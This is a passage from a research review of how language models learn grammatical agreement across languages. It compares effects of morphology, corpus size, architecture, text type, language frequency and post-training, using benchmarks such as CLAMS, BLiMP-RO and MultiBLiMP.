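- **Token boundaries.** Tokenizers might cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. In fact, they found the boundary between a stem and its ending more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%).
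- **Inefficient tokens.** Texts in agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens, but this didn't predict perplexity. How evenly a tokenizer used its vocabulary explained only a small part of the gap.
- **Unequal data.** The same content takes up more bytes in some languages than in others, partly because of their writing systems. If a language needs three times as many bytes as English, 10 megabytes of its text contain only a third as much content.

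The Goldfish models correct for the last problem by giving such languages proportionally more text. Their average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, a difference of about 8%. Arnett and Bergen report a p-value of 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and conclude that differences in the amount of data explain the gap. (Their published test statistic, t = 1.18, would give a p-value of about 0.24, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

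Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) argue in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* that this conclusion doesn't follow. A p-value above 0.05 means the test failed to confirm a gap, not that the gap has disappeared. The Goldfish models also differ from the earlier ones in their languages, tokenizers and vocabulary sizes, any of which could have changed the result. Arnett and Bergen did not report the average gap before the correction, so readers can't calculate how much of it the extra data removed. Poelman and colleagues propose training two models for each language that differ only in whether the amount of text has been corrected.

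They also object to comparing perplexity across languages at all. The Spanish *Sabe jugar al ajedrez* can be translated as *Do you know how to play chess* or *Can you play chess*. One translation may be easier for an English model to predict than the Spanish sentence is for a Spanish model, and the other harder, so the choice of translation can determine which language looks easier.

Unequal data thus plausibly causes part of the gap, but how much is unknown. How tokenizers split words may also matter. *Morphology Matters* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that several measures of rich morphology correlated with higher surprisal in LSTMs that used a standard subword tokenizer. Splitting words along linguistic lines reduced the effect. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, concludes that the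 effect of morphology depends on the tokenizer and the amount of data, and that the gap between languages becomes much smaller when researchers control for both.

These findings don't answer the question about agreement, because a model with lower perplexity in one language can be worse at agreement than a model with higher perplexity in another. Mueller and colleagues' French and Russian LSTMs had the lowest perplexities, at about 35, but French ranked fourth on CLAMS and Russian third. The German LSTM ranked first with a perplexity of about 46. Within a single language, the two measures are more closely related. Gulordava and colleagues compared 68 LSTMs per language and found that those with lower perplexity were usually better at agreement.

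### Shared machinery in newer models

The agreement experiments above used LSTMs or an early version of BERT. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how newer multilingual models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, produce verb endings for person and number. They gave a model a verb and a pronoun, such as "I", and recorded the probability it gave each verb form. They then replaced the output of one attention head, a small part of the transformer's attention mechanism, with its output for another pronoun, such as "she". If this raised the probability of the verb form for "she", the head was involved in agreement.

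The heads involved were more similar among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject than between those languages and the four whose verbs don't. English fell in between, and was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs add *-s*, than in forms without an ending. A multilingual model may therefore handle English *-s* partly with heads that it also uses for languages with richer verb endings. Gidi and colleagues analysed only examples that the models got right, so their results don't show whether models make fewer agreement errors in languages with richer verb endings.

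## How much do architecture and corpus size matter when models are trained from scratch?

Published models usually differ in architecture, size and training text at once, so comparing them rarely shows why one is better at agreement than another. For example, two early transformers, GPT and BERT, differed in both training task and corpus size. GPT was trained to predict the next word on about 1 billion words, and BERT was trained to predict hidden words on 3.3 billion. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) compared published scores for English number agreement and found that BERT did worse than GPT on several constructions despite its larger corpus. The cause could be the training task, the choice of text or the test, in which BERT was given only the words before the verb.

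To separate such causes, researchers train their own models from scratch and change one thing at a time.

### Early experiments in English

Van Schijndel and colleagues trained 125 LSTMs on Wikipedia text. For every combination of five corpus sizes (2 to 80 million words) and five layer sizes (100 to 1,600 units), they trained five models, each on a different sample of text. They tested number agreement on Marvin and Linzen's sentences, using only common verbs such as *has* and *have* so that even the smallest corpus contained both forms of each verb.

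They used a Bayes factor to test whether each increase changed accuracy. It compares how well the results fit a change with how well they fit no change. A value above 10 is strong evidence of a change, and a value below 1 favours no change.

| Larger corpus | Bayes factor | Larger layers | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 million words | 5,508.8 | 100 to 200 units | 768.5 |
| 10 to 20 million | 0.1 | 200 to 400 | 63.5 |
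| 20 to 40 million | 12.9 | 400 to 800 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 80 million | 0.2 | 800 to 1,600 | 0.1 |

More training text helped with some constructions more than others. When the verb came right after its subject, accuracy was 95.6% with 2 million words and above 99% with 10 million. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, accuracy kept improving with more text. The LSTMs performed poorly on short coordinations such as *the authors laugh and have books*, even though no other noun comes between the subject and the second verb. Training on more than 10 million words did not help with these.

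Van Schijndel and colleagues also estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every doubling of the corpus would remove the same share of errors, r, as the doubling from 20 to 40 million words:

error after k doublings = current error × (1 − r)ᵏ

On this assumption, every construction still below human accuracy would need more than 10 billion words. The estimate depends heavily on r. Suppose an LSTM trained on 40 million words has an error rate of 20%, and people have an error rate of 5%. The LSTM needs about 13 doublings, or 370 billion words, if each doubling removes 10% of the errors, but about six doublings, or 3 billion words, if each removes 20%. The estimate applies only to LSTMs. GPT-2, a transformer, came within two percentage points of human judges on subject-verb agreement in BLiMP.

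In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) tested twelve English versions of RoBERTa, a masked transformer similar to BERT. Other researchers had trained these models on 1 million to 1 billion words, with three models for each corpus size. The models trained on the most text did best in only three of six groups of grammar tests. Two of the models trained on 100 million words differed by 15 points in average score, and the better one beat all three models trained on 1 billion. Models trained on the same amount of text had different training settings, so comparing only one model per corpus size could easily give the wrong answer. The models trained on 1 million words were also smaller than the rest, at 45 million parameters instead of 125 million, which may explain part of their low scores.

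*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* varied architecture and corpus size separately, using 1 to 42 million tokens of English news. Across 34 sets of tests, architecture mattered more than corpus size. Size mattered more for agreement than for most other tests, and models trained on the smallest corpus did poorly on it. One network trained on sentences with syntax trees matched a model trained without trees on about 100 times as much text. In the French experiment by An and colleagues, however, syntax trees gave no clear advantage.

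Part of the apparent effect of architecture may come from the tokenizer. The GPT-2 models in this experiment did well when trained on the larger corpora, but they took their subword tokens from the original GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, its scores fell sharply.

### Romanian models with up to 10 million words

*BLiMP-RO* extends this kind of experiment to Romanian, a language with grammatical gender. Its 50 phenomena fall into ten domains, including agreement, word order, negation and the short pronouns that attach to verbs. The benchmark has 493 hand-written pairs, on which native speakers averaged 96%. The researchers also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to generate 120 pairs for each phenomenon, and kept the 5,942 that all the human annotators accepted.

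They trained models on two kinds of text. The first was 10 million words of captions from children's YouTube videos. The second was about 1 million words from a collection introduced in *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) and assembled to resemble the language children encounter. Its Romanian part mixes speech to children, children's books and film subtitles.

Almost all the captions came from automatic speech recognition, which could have introduced agreement errors, so a native speaker transcribed 40 one-minute clips for comparison. The captions had a word error rate of 4.0%, but only 9 of the 864 words that carry agreement had the wrong person, number or gender. Caption errors are therefore unlikely to explain poor agreement scores.

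The two architectures were GPT-2, which learns only to predict the next token, and GPT-BERT, which also learns to predict hidden tokens. The researchers trained each model five times with different random seeds. They set aside part of the captions, so the largest training set had 8.2 million words.

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of words, N:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀ N

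The slope b is the gain from ten times as much text. Over 15 caption sets, it was 8.6 percentage points for GPT-2 and 9.1 for GPT-BERT, so doubling the text added about 2.7 points. The slopes on the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP were almost the same, at 8.3 and 9.0.

A larger corpus also meant more training steps, because every model went through its text 20 times. To check whether the extra steps caused the gain, the researchers gave the models trained on 1 million words as many steps as those trained on 10 million. The larger corpus still raised scores by 10.1 points for GPT-2 and 6.7 for GPT-BERT, so the gain came from the additional text.

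The scores for five of the corpus sizes, with hand-written and generated pairs combined, show that the two architectures improved differently.

| Words of captions | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT | Lead of GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 55.6% | 56.6% | 1.0 |
| 0.8 million | 62.2% | 66.9% | 4.7 |
| 2 million | 67.1% | 71.5% | 4.4 |
| 5 million | 70.3% | 73.6% | 3.3 |
| 8.2 million | 72.1% | 73.9% | 1.8 |

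GPT-BERT scored higher than GPT-2 at every corpus size, but its lead peaked at around 1 million words and then shrank. The last increase in corpus size raised GPT-BERT's score by 0.3 points and GPT-2's by 1.8, so GPT-2 might catch up with more text. But on the hand-written pairs alone, GPT-BERT still led by 5 points when trained on the full set of captions.

It is also unclear how much of GPT-BERT's lead comes from its architecture, because it also had a smaller token vocabulary, a different optimizer and shorter stretches of text to learn from. In their own experiments, Jumelet and colleagues found that GPT-2 consistently beat GPT-BERT on MultiBLiMP, but they had not searched extensively for good GPT-BERT settings. The ranking of the two models when training text is limited may therefore depend on how carefully researchers tune them.

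### Agreement starts low

The Romanian models were particularly bad at agreement when trained on little text. The next table compares RoGPT2, a Romanian GPT-2 that other researchers trained on a much larger corpus, with models trained on 1 and 10 million words of captions. The scores for people cover only the hand-written pairs.

| What must agree | People | GPT-2, 1M | GPT-2, 10M | GPT-BERT, 1M | GPT-BERT, 10M | RoGPT2 |
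|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb with subject | 95.7% | 50.8% | 65.9% | 60.2% | 72.9% | 96.0% |
| Demonstrative | 96.2% | 60.8% | 74.9% | 66.8% | 74.9% | 98.4% |
| Adjective | 94.8% | 47.0% | 63.0% | 54.7% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| Participle | 98.8% | 51.5% | 54.6% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 92.3% |
| **All agreement pairs** | **95.4%** | **54.7%** | **65.2%** | **58.7%** | **67.5%** | **95.5%** |

When trained on 1 million words, GPT-2 was close to chance on verbs, adjectives and participles. With 10 million words, it improved on verbs and adjectives but hardly on participles. This may be because the Romanian participle has a fixed form in the ordinary past tense, as in *fata a plecat* ("the girl left"), and agrees with the subject only in constructions such as the passive *casa a fost vândută* ("the house was sold"). Passives are probably rare in children's videos, so the models would have seen the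 fixed form far more often.

The scores don't show how well the models learned gender. Romanian adjectives and participles change for both gender and number, and *BLiMP-RO* doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Its "gender and number" phenomenon, which is outside the agreement domain, also combines them. Separating them would take some care, because Romanian neuter nouns take masculine forms in the singular and feminine forms in the plural.

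Training on more text did not improve every part of grammar. GPT-2's score on sentence pairs testing the placement of short pronouns in negative commands fell from 47.0% with 1 million words of captions to 29.5% with 10 million. A GPT-2 trained on the 1 million words from BabyBabelLM scored 81.5% on the same pairs.

### The kind of text

That example is extreme, but the mixed BabyBabelLM text was also better on average. With about 1 million words of training text, GPT-2 scored 5.4 points higher when trained on the mixed text than on captions, and GPT-BERT scored 3.9 points higher. To find out why, the researchers trained models on 238,600 words from each source separately.

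| Training text | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 63.8% | 66.4% |
| Film subtitles | 64.0% | 65.9% |
| Video captions | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| Speech to children | 53.1% | 50.5% |

Models trained on books and subtitles scored about 4 points higher than models trained on captions, roughly the gain from tripling the amount of captions. Both models scored close to chance when trained on speech to children. Vocabulary may explain part of the difference between sources, because the BabyBabelLM text contains 65.9% of the distinct words in the test and the captions contain 58.7%.

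The advantage did not extend to agreement. On the agreement pairs, GPT-2 scored 55.4% after training on BabyBabelLM and 54.7% after training on the same amount of captions. GPT-BERT scored 3 points higher after training on captions. These scores are too close to chance to show which text would be better for agreement once the models have learned more agreement.

### Speech to children or Wikipedia?

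An influential 2021 study of English suggested that speech to children might be especially good training text, because a small model trained on it rivalled a much larger one trained on ordinary writing. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of text in English, French and German. It tested number agreement in all three languages and other parts of grammar only in English.

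Padovani and colleagues trained some models on speech to children from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations between children and adults, and others on Wikipedia. Within each language, the two texts were the same size, between 2.3 and 4.3 million words. On BLiMP, the English models did equally well with either text. On CLAMS, which tests only number agreement, the models trained on Wikipedia did better in all three languages. But many of the nouns in CLAMS, such as *surgeon*, are much rarer in speech to children than in an encyclopedia, so the test may have favoured the Wikipedia models.

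Their solution was a new version called FIT-CLAMS. They chose nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora, sorted them into ten groups by frequency and picked words from across this range. They did this once using the frequencies in CHILDES and once using those in Wikipedia, which gave two sets of test sentences. One English pair is *the resident awaits* and *the residents awaits*. The verb stays the same and the noun changes, so the researchers can compare the probability of a single word in two contexts:

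Δ = log P(verb | correct subject) − log P(verb | wrong subject)

A positive value means that the model passes. This also avoids the problem of a tokenizer splitting *await* and *awaits* differently.

| Training text | Source of the test words | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | CHILDES | 63% | 78% | 73% |
| CHILDES | Wikipedia | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | CHILDES | 72% | 86% | 83% |
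| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75% | 88% | 82% |

The models trained on Wikipedia did 8 to 10 points better even with words chosen from CHILDES, so vocabulary can't explain the whole difference. Sentence structure is another likely cause. The average sentence has about six words in CHILDES and 22 to 39 in the Wikipedia samples, depending on the language. Few sentences in CHILDES have a relative clause between the subject and its verb, but many in FIT-CLAMS do. Children also learn from the situation and from other people's reactions, so the weak results don't mean that speech like that in CHILDES is bad for them.

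The study also compares GPT-2 and RoBERTa relatively fairly, because the models had the same number and size of layers. On the original CLAMS, GPT-2 scored 3 to 11 points higher than RoBERTa in five of the six combinations of language and text, and 1 point lower in the other. GPT-2 may have had a slight advantage because Padovani and colleagues used its best checkpoint but RoBERTa's final one.

These small transformers came close to the LSTMs that Mueller and colleagues had trained on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia. On CLAMS, the French GPT-2 scored 80% after training on 2.3 million words, while the French LSTMs scored 83%. The gap was 6 points in English and 9 in German. The transformer architecture may need less text to learn agreement, but the GPT-2 models also used subword tokens and went through their text many times. Only a comparison using the same text and tokens could show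 which of these differences matters.

### Equal amounts of text in other languages

BabyBabelLM covers 45 languages and gives each about as much content as 100, 10 or 1 million words of English. Jumelet and colleagues adjusted the number of bytes for each language, as in the Goldfish models. They trained a small GPT-2 with 17.1 million parameters on each language and tested the models on MultiBLiMP. These are the scores for some of the languages with grammatical gender:

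| Amount of text | Romance languages | Slavic languages | Germanic languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | French 94.1% | Bulgarian 90.8%, Ukrainian 88.6% | German 88.6% |
| 10 million words | Spanish 83.0%, Portuguese 80.7%, Italian 77.5% | Polish 75.9% | – |
| 1 million words | Romanian 74.1% | Czech 59.0%, Russian 58.5% | Icelandic 71.6% |

In the Romance and Slavic families, accuracy was higher with more text. But each row contains different languages, so comparing rows doesn't measure the effect of corpus size the way the Romanian experiment does. At 1 million words, Romanian was almost 16 points ahead of Russian, a larger gap than between French and Spanish.

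The type of text varies too. When Jumelet and colleagues ran out of suitable material, they added text from other sources, mainly film subtitles. This added text makes up 79% of the French corpus but 5% of the Italian one. They recommend taking these differences into account when comparing languages. The results also combine number, person and gender, and the German pairs do not test gender.

Scores for the same language and corpus are comparable only if the rest of the experiment is also the same. The BabyBabelLM model for Romanian scored 74.1% on MultiBLiMP. In the *BLiMP-RO* experiments, a GPT-2 with over six times as many parameters scored only 64% after training on most of the same text, but the two teams used different training settings and scored the sentences differently. The 10-point gap is about as large as the gain from training on ten times as many captions.

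### How pretrained models compare

The Romanian experiment also included four models that other teams had trained on much more text. RoGPT2 and RoBERT, a Romanian BERT, have 115 to 124 million parameters, while the multilingual EuroLLM and Salamandra have 9 billion and 7 billion.

| Model | Hand-written pairs | Generated pairs | MultiBLiMP, Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10M words of captions | 73% | 72% | 68% |
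| GPT-BERT, 10M words of captions | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| RoGPT2 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| RoBERT | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| EuroLLM | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Salamandra | 82% | 90% | 94% |

The models trained on captions did worse on MultiBLiMP, which tests only agreement, than on the broader *BLiMP-RO*, while the pretrained models did better on MultiBLiMP. Models thus seem to need more text to learn agreement than to learn some other parts of Romanian grammar, but those trained on enough text make few agreement errors.

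EuroLLM scored 96% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs but only 82% on the hand-written ones, so the MultiBLiMP score alone would overstate how well it handles Romanian grammar. The hand-written pairs cover a wider range of phenomena, but this cannot explain the whole gap, because EuroLLM scored 91% on generated pairs that cover the same 50 phenomena. Perhaps sentences written by a language model are closer to what other models predict, while linguists choose less common examples.

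The scoring method could also contribute. *BLiMP-RO* uses SLOR, which adjusts for length and token frequency. On the hand-written pairs, RoGPT2 scored 90.4% by SLOR and 93.9% by total log probability, while the GPT-2 trained on 10 million words of captions scored 72.5% and 63.2%. The gap between the two models is therefore about 18 points by SLOR and 31 by total log probability. *BLiMP-RO* doesn't give EuroLLM's score by total log probability, so it is unclear how much SLOR lowered it.

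### Tests of gender alone

There is good evidence that corpus size affects number agreement and Romanian grammar overall, but much less evidence about gender. Among An and colleagues' French models, only the one trained on the larger corpus followed the gender of nouns. That corpus was web text and the smaller one was a treebank, so the kind of text may also have mattered. The LSTM that Sukumaran and colleagues trained on 80 million tokens was already nearly perfect on simple gender agreement, so a larger corpus could hardly help with common nouns.

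The best evidence on architecture comes from the later French study, in which Sukumaran and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text. The LSTM scored about 5 points higher on familiar nouns, but a different optimizer lowered the transformer's score by 9 points, so the gap doesn't show that LSTMs are better at learning gender.

Corpus size may still matter more for gender than for number, because a model may have to learn each noun's gender separately. A noun that occurs once in a million words would appear about once in the smaller Romanian caption corpus and eight times in the larger one. The French LSTM often needed only one example to learn a noun's gender, but it had already learned the agreement rules. Sorting the nouns in a gender test by their frequency in the training text, as FIT-CLAMS does for number, would help show whether a larger corpus improves the model's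 grasp of the agreement rule or mainly adds nouns whose gender it has learned.

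## Why do large multilingual models do better in some languages than in others?

Large multilingual models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar in 30 languages, reports that the archive is 41% English, 4.6% French and 0.05% Nepali. Models are usually better at grammatical agreement in languages with more web text, though script, related languages, tokenization and post-training also seem to matter.

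### Scores by language frequency

Jumelet and colleagues ran 42 models on MultiBLiMP, which tests number, person and gender agreement. Two base models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, tied for the best average at 90.2%.

Developers rarely publish the make-up of their training text, so the researchers estimated each language's share from existing language counts for a part of Common Crawl with 3.9 trillion tokens. They ranked the languages by frequency and split them into three groups. The table gives the average accuracy of five base models.

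| Model | Rarest 60% of languages | Next 30% | Most frequent 10% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2% | 90.3% | 96.2% | 86.9% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 72.6% | 92.0% | 95.7% | 85.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 82.7% |

The overall figures give the rarest languages less weight than an equal average would. If every language counted equally, Gemma's average would be 0.6 × 78.3 + 0.3 × 96.3 + 0.1 × 98.0, or about 85.7%. Chen and Jumelet, who count every language equally, report 84.2% for the same model.

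Of the two best models, Llama did better in Gothic (75.4% against 55.9%) and Gemma did better in Icelandic (96.0% against 91.0%). Google trained Gemma 3 on a balanced mixture of 140 languages, and Jumelet and colleagues think this balance explains why it beat two more specialized models, EuroLLM and Aya, on those models' own languages. But it beat EuroLLM, a model a third of its size, by only 0.4 points, and Aya by 0.1. Gemma 3 27B also came first in *BLiMPPI*, which tests polarity items rather than agreement. Multilingual models also did worst there in languages with less text.

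### Model size and post-training

To find out which properties of a model matter, Jumelet and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while the others stay the same:

average accuracy ≈ family baseline + 4.30 × size − 3.29 × post-training

The last factor is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model. A post-trained model therefore scores about 3.3 percentage points lower than a base model of the same size and family.

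The positive coefficient for size means larger models score higher. The coefficient can't be the gain per billion parameters, because the formula would then predict that Llama 3 70B scores 267 points above Llama 3 8B. If it is the gain per tenfold increase in parameters, the formula predicts a difference of about 4 points between these two models, close to the actual 3.3.

Together, the three factors account for 93.6% of the variation in average accuracy. That includes the family baseline, which covers whatever the models in a family have in common, such as their training text and tokenizer, so the 93.6% can't be attributed to size and post-training alone.

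Increasing model size also did little to close the gap between languages. Llama 3 70B was significantly better than the 8B version in 48 languages and significantly worse in none, but the gains were gradual. Its average was 3.9 points higher in the rarest languages and 1.6 points higher in the most frequent ones, which still left the rarest almost 17 points behind.

### What makes a pair easier or harder

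A second regression predicts the log-probability difference within a pair, which measures how strongly a model prefers the correct sentence. Jumelet and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and the small single-language Goldfish models. They standardized the numerical factors, so the coefficient for each one shows how the preference changes when that factor rises by one standard deviation.

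| Factor | Preference for the correct sentence |
|---|---|
| Type of agreement | Largest for person |
| More words between subject and verb | No smaller |
| Words in between that conflict with the subject (attractors) | Smaller |
| Words in between that match the subject | Larger |
| Higher perplexity of the correct sentence | Much smaller |
| Correct form has more subword tokens than the wrong form | Smaller |
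| More frequent language | Larger for Llama and Gemma, but not for Goldfish |

The result for distance surprised the researchers, since a model might be expected to lose track of a subject many words back. One possible explanation is that the regression counts attractors separately. A longer gap usually contains more nouns that could mislead the model, but because these nouns have their own coefficient, the distance coefficient covers only the effect of additional neutral words. The French LSTM that Sukumaran and colleagues tested also made more gender agreement errors after attractors but not after neutral words.

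Subword tokenization could matter for gender in particular. A tokenizer may keep a masculine form such as *prudent* whole but split the feminine *prudente*. This could make a model look biased towards the masculine even if it knows the noun's gender.

Jumelet and colleagues connect the effect to earlier evidence that multilingual tokenizers reserve too few tokens for some languages. But tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, so the forms they split are usually rarer. The regression partly adjusts for rarity by including the perplexity of the correct sentence, but it doesn't include the frequency of the two competing forms. Some of the apparent effect of splitting may therefore come from word frequency.

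The last row suggests that the large models are more accurate in frequent languages because they have more text to learn from in those languages. The Goldfish models had a similar amount of training text for each language, and they don't do better in the frequent ones. If frequent languages had easier grammar or easier test sentences, the Goldfish models should do better in them too.

### Pretraining or post-training in a language

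A developer could try to improve a model's Latvian by adding Latvian text to its pretraining or its post-training. To investigate which works better, Jumelet and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two models of similar size. EuroLLM 9B was pretrained on 35 mostly European languages, 32 of which are in MultiBLiMP. Aya Expanse 8B was post-trained on 23 languages, 18 of which are in MultiBLiMP.

For each language, the researchers used a McNemar test, which considers only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

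| Comparison | Target languages where the specialized model is better | All languages where Llama is better |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM and Llama, base versions | 19 of 32 (59%) | 31 |
| Aya and Llama, post-trained versions | 8 of 18 (44%) | 43 |

EuroLLM scored much higher than Llama in some of its target languages, with 96.6% against 82.5% in Latvian and 96.3% against 85.5% in Slovak. It did much worse in languages outside its pretraining list, with 67.8% against Llama's 85.3% in Icelandic and 71.2% against 88.1% in Hebrew.

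Jumelet and colleagues conclude that pretraining in a language has a stronger effect than post-training in it. The counts are weak evidence for this, because a difference between 59% and 44% could easily arise by chance with so few languages. Aya also had less room to improve on Llama, since the base version of Llama 3 8B already averaged 95.2% in Aya's target languages, compared with 92.7% in EuroLLM's. Aya and Llama differ in their pretraining too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. A cleaner test would start from one base model and post-train copies of it on different languages.

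### Models released in 2026

Chen and Jumelet repeated the evaluation with newer models and sorted the languages by number of Common Crawl tokens instead of by rank. The table compares base versions of three models from 2026 with two of their predecessors, again for number, person and gender agreement combined.

| Model | Up to 10 million tokens (36 languages) | 10 million to 1 billion (20) | 1 to 100 billion (38) | Over 100 billion (7) | All, counted equally |
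|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 66.7% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 68.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B (2025) | 63.3% | 81.1% | 93.2% | 97.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B (2026) | 66.3% | 86.4% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 83.5% |
| TinyAya 3.35B (2026) | 62.1% | 74.1% | 88.0% | 97.6% | 76.7% |

The newer Gemma and Qwen models are better in every group, with large gains in some languages. Between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.4% in Icelandic, from 75.0% to 90.1% in Faroese, and from 53.8% to 82.2% in Komi-Zyrian, a Uralic language of Russia. But the gap between the most and least frequent languages is still 30 points for Gemma 4 and 32 for Qwen 3.5. It is even wider for TinyAya, although its developer, Cohere, emphasized languages with little text.

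Chen and Jumelet also estimated that, across all the base models, accuracy was about 5.9 percentage points higher for a language with ten times as many Common Crawl tokens. This difference hardly changed between generations. It was 6.1 points for both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, 5.5 for Qwen 3 and 5.6 for Qwen 3.5. New models have thus improved mainly by doing better overall, while languages with more text have kept about the same advantage.

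A constant gain per tenfold increase is only an approximation, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. In the table, Gemma 4 gains about 20 points between the first and second groups but only 1 between the third and fourth. Jumelet and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve, which flattens at the top, to their own results for Gemma 3 27B.

A model with a low average in rare languages can still have strong preferences in some pairs, both right and wrong. In its clearest tenth of pairs, Gemma 3 27B preferred the correct sentence about as strongly in the least frequent group of languages as in the most frequent group. In the worst tenth of pairs from the least frequent group, it made the wrong sentence at least e⁵ (about 150) times as probable as the correct one. Such strong preferences for the wrong sentence may mean that the model applies a rule from another language, or that the sentence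 marked wrong is acceptable.

### What post-training takes away

The loss from post-training averaged 3.3 points but varied widely among the 2026 models. With every language weighted equally, Gemma 4 31B lost 9.5 points and Qwen 3.5 35B lost only 1.0. Chen and Jumelet could not identify the reason, because the developers have not published their post-training methods.

Equal losses in percentage points can mean different things when the starting scores differ. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide the loss by the base model's lead over chance:

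relative loss = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%)

For Gemma 3 27B, Hebrew accuracy fell from 92.2% to 84.3%, a relative loss of about 19% (7.9 of the 42.2 points above 50%). English accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.2%, a relative loss of about 6% (3.0 of 49.2 points). In the most frequent group, the average relative loss in the Gemma 3 family shrank from 23.4% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 7.1% for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the least frequent group, it shrank only from 35.9% to 20.6%.

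Studies of single languages show similar losses after post-training. In Urdu, Adeeba and colleagues found that the base versions of Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B did significantly better than the post-trained versions. In French, Beauchemin and colleagues report that post-training lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on standard negation from 96.49% to 85.09%. They suggest that the model may have partly forgotten formal grammar, or that post-training in English may not suit a French test.

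For Gemma 4, Chen and Jumelet compared the results pair by pair:

| Base version | Post-trained version | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 78.2% |
| Correct | Wrong | 14.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 2.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.5% |

The model mostly lost pairs on which its preference had been weak, but this doesn't explain why losses were more common in rare languages. Among pairs with equally strong preferences in the base model, the odds of a loss were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the least frequent languages as in the most frequent ones, depending on the model family. Losses were also more common for rarer grammatical features. Gemma 4 lost 37.4% of the pairs that involved the dual, a form for exactly two, and 21.5% of those that involved the plural.

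The model may have kept the rules despite these losses. Chen and Jumelet placed the test sentences inside a chat format for post-trained models but gave them to base models as plain text, so part of the drop may come from the format. Post-trained Gemma 4 also did better when asked directly which sentence was correct than when scored by sentence probability. In five older models, Gidi and colleagues found that post-training largely preserved the similarity between languages in the components used for verb agreement. Post-training may therefore change the probabilities a model gives ordinary sentences more than it changes the agreement rules.

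### More than the amount of text

Common Crawl is only a rough guide to a model's training data, because developers filter web pages, add books and other sources, and may deliberately include more of some languages. Chen and Jumelet's regressions, which use Common Crawl counts and the rank of a model's size within its family, explain between 54% and 65% of the variation in accuracy. Other factors, including noise from languages with very few test pairs, must account for the rest.

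Training on related languages is one likely factor. Middle French and Gothic both have fewer than 10 million tokens in Common Crawl, but the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 97.3% in Middle French and 59.3% in Gothic. Middle French is close to modern French, which makes up a huge amount of the model's training text, while Gothic has no close living relative. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual training, found that training on one language helps more with another when the two share a script or belong to the same family, with script having the stronger effect.

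Languages with a lot of training text often also share an alphabet and much of their grammar with other languages, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these similarities from the effect of the amount of text. Spanish has plenty of text of its own, and also shares the Latin alphabet with English and much of its grammar with French, Italian and Portuguese.

Hindi and Urdu have very similar grammars but different scripts, which makes them useful to compare. TinyAya's base version scored 96.5% in Urdu but 67.0% in Hindi, although both languages have over a billion tokens in Common Crawl. The largest model in each of the other five families scored above 98% in Hindi, so Hindi agreement isn't hard in itself. The cause could be TinyAya's training mixture or the way its tokenizer handles the Devanagari script, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

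Translation results suggest that language family isn't the whole explanation. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.5, translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back, then measured how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. A language's average score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. The correlation was also 0.86 within the Indo-European family and 0.84 among the other languages. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having very little web text. The researchers suggest that good translated texts, which Maltese has as an official EU language, can make up for a lack of web pages.

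The gap between languages was smaller for newer models in this test. Over the period the models cover, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for languages with the most text. But preserving meaning is a different skill from grammatical agreement, so these results don't show that the grammar gap is closing as fast.

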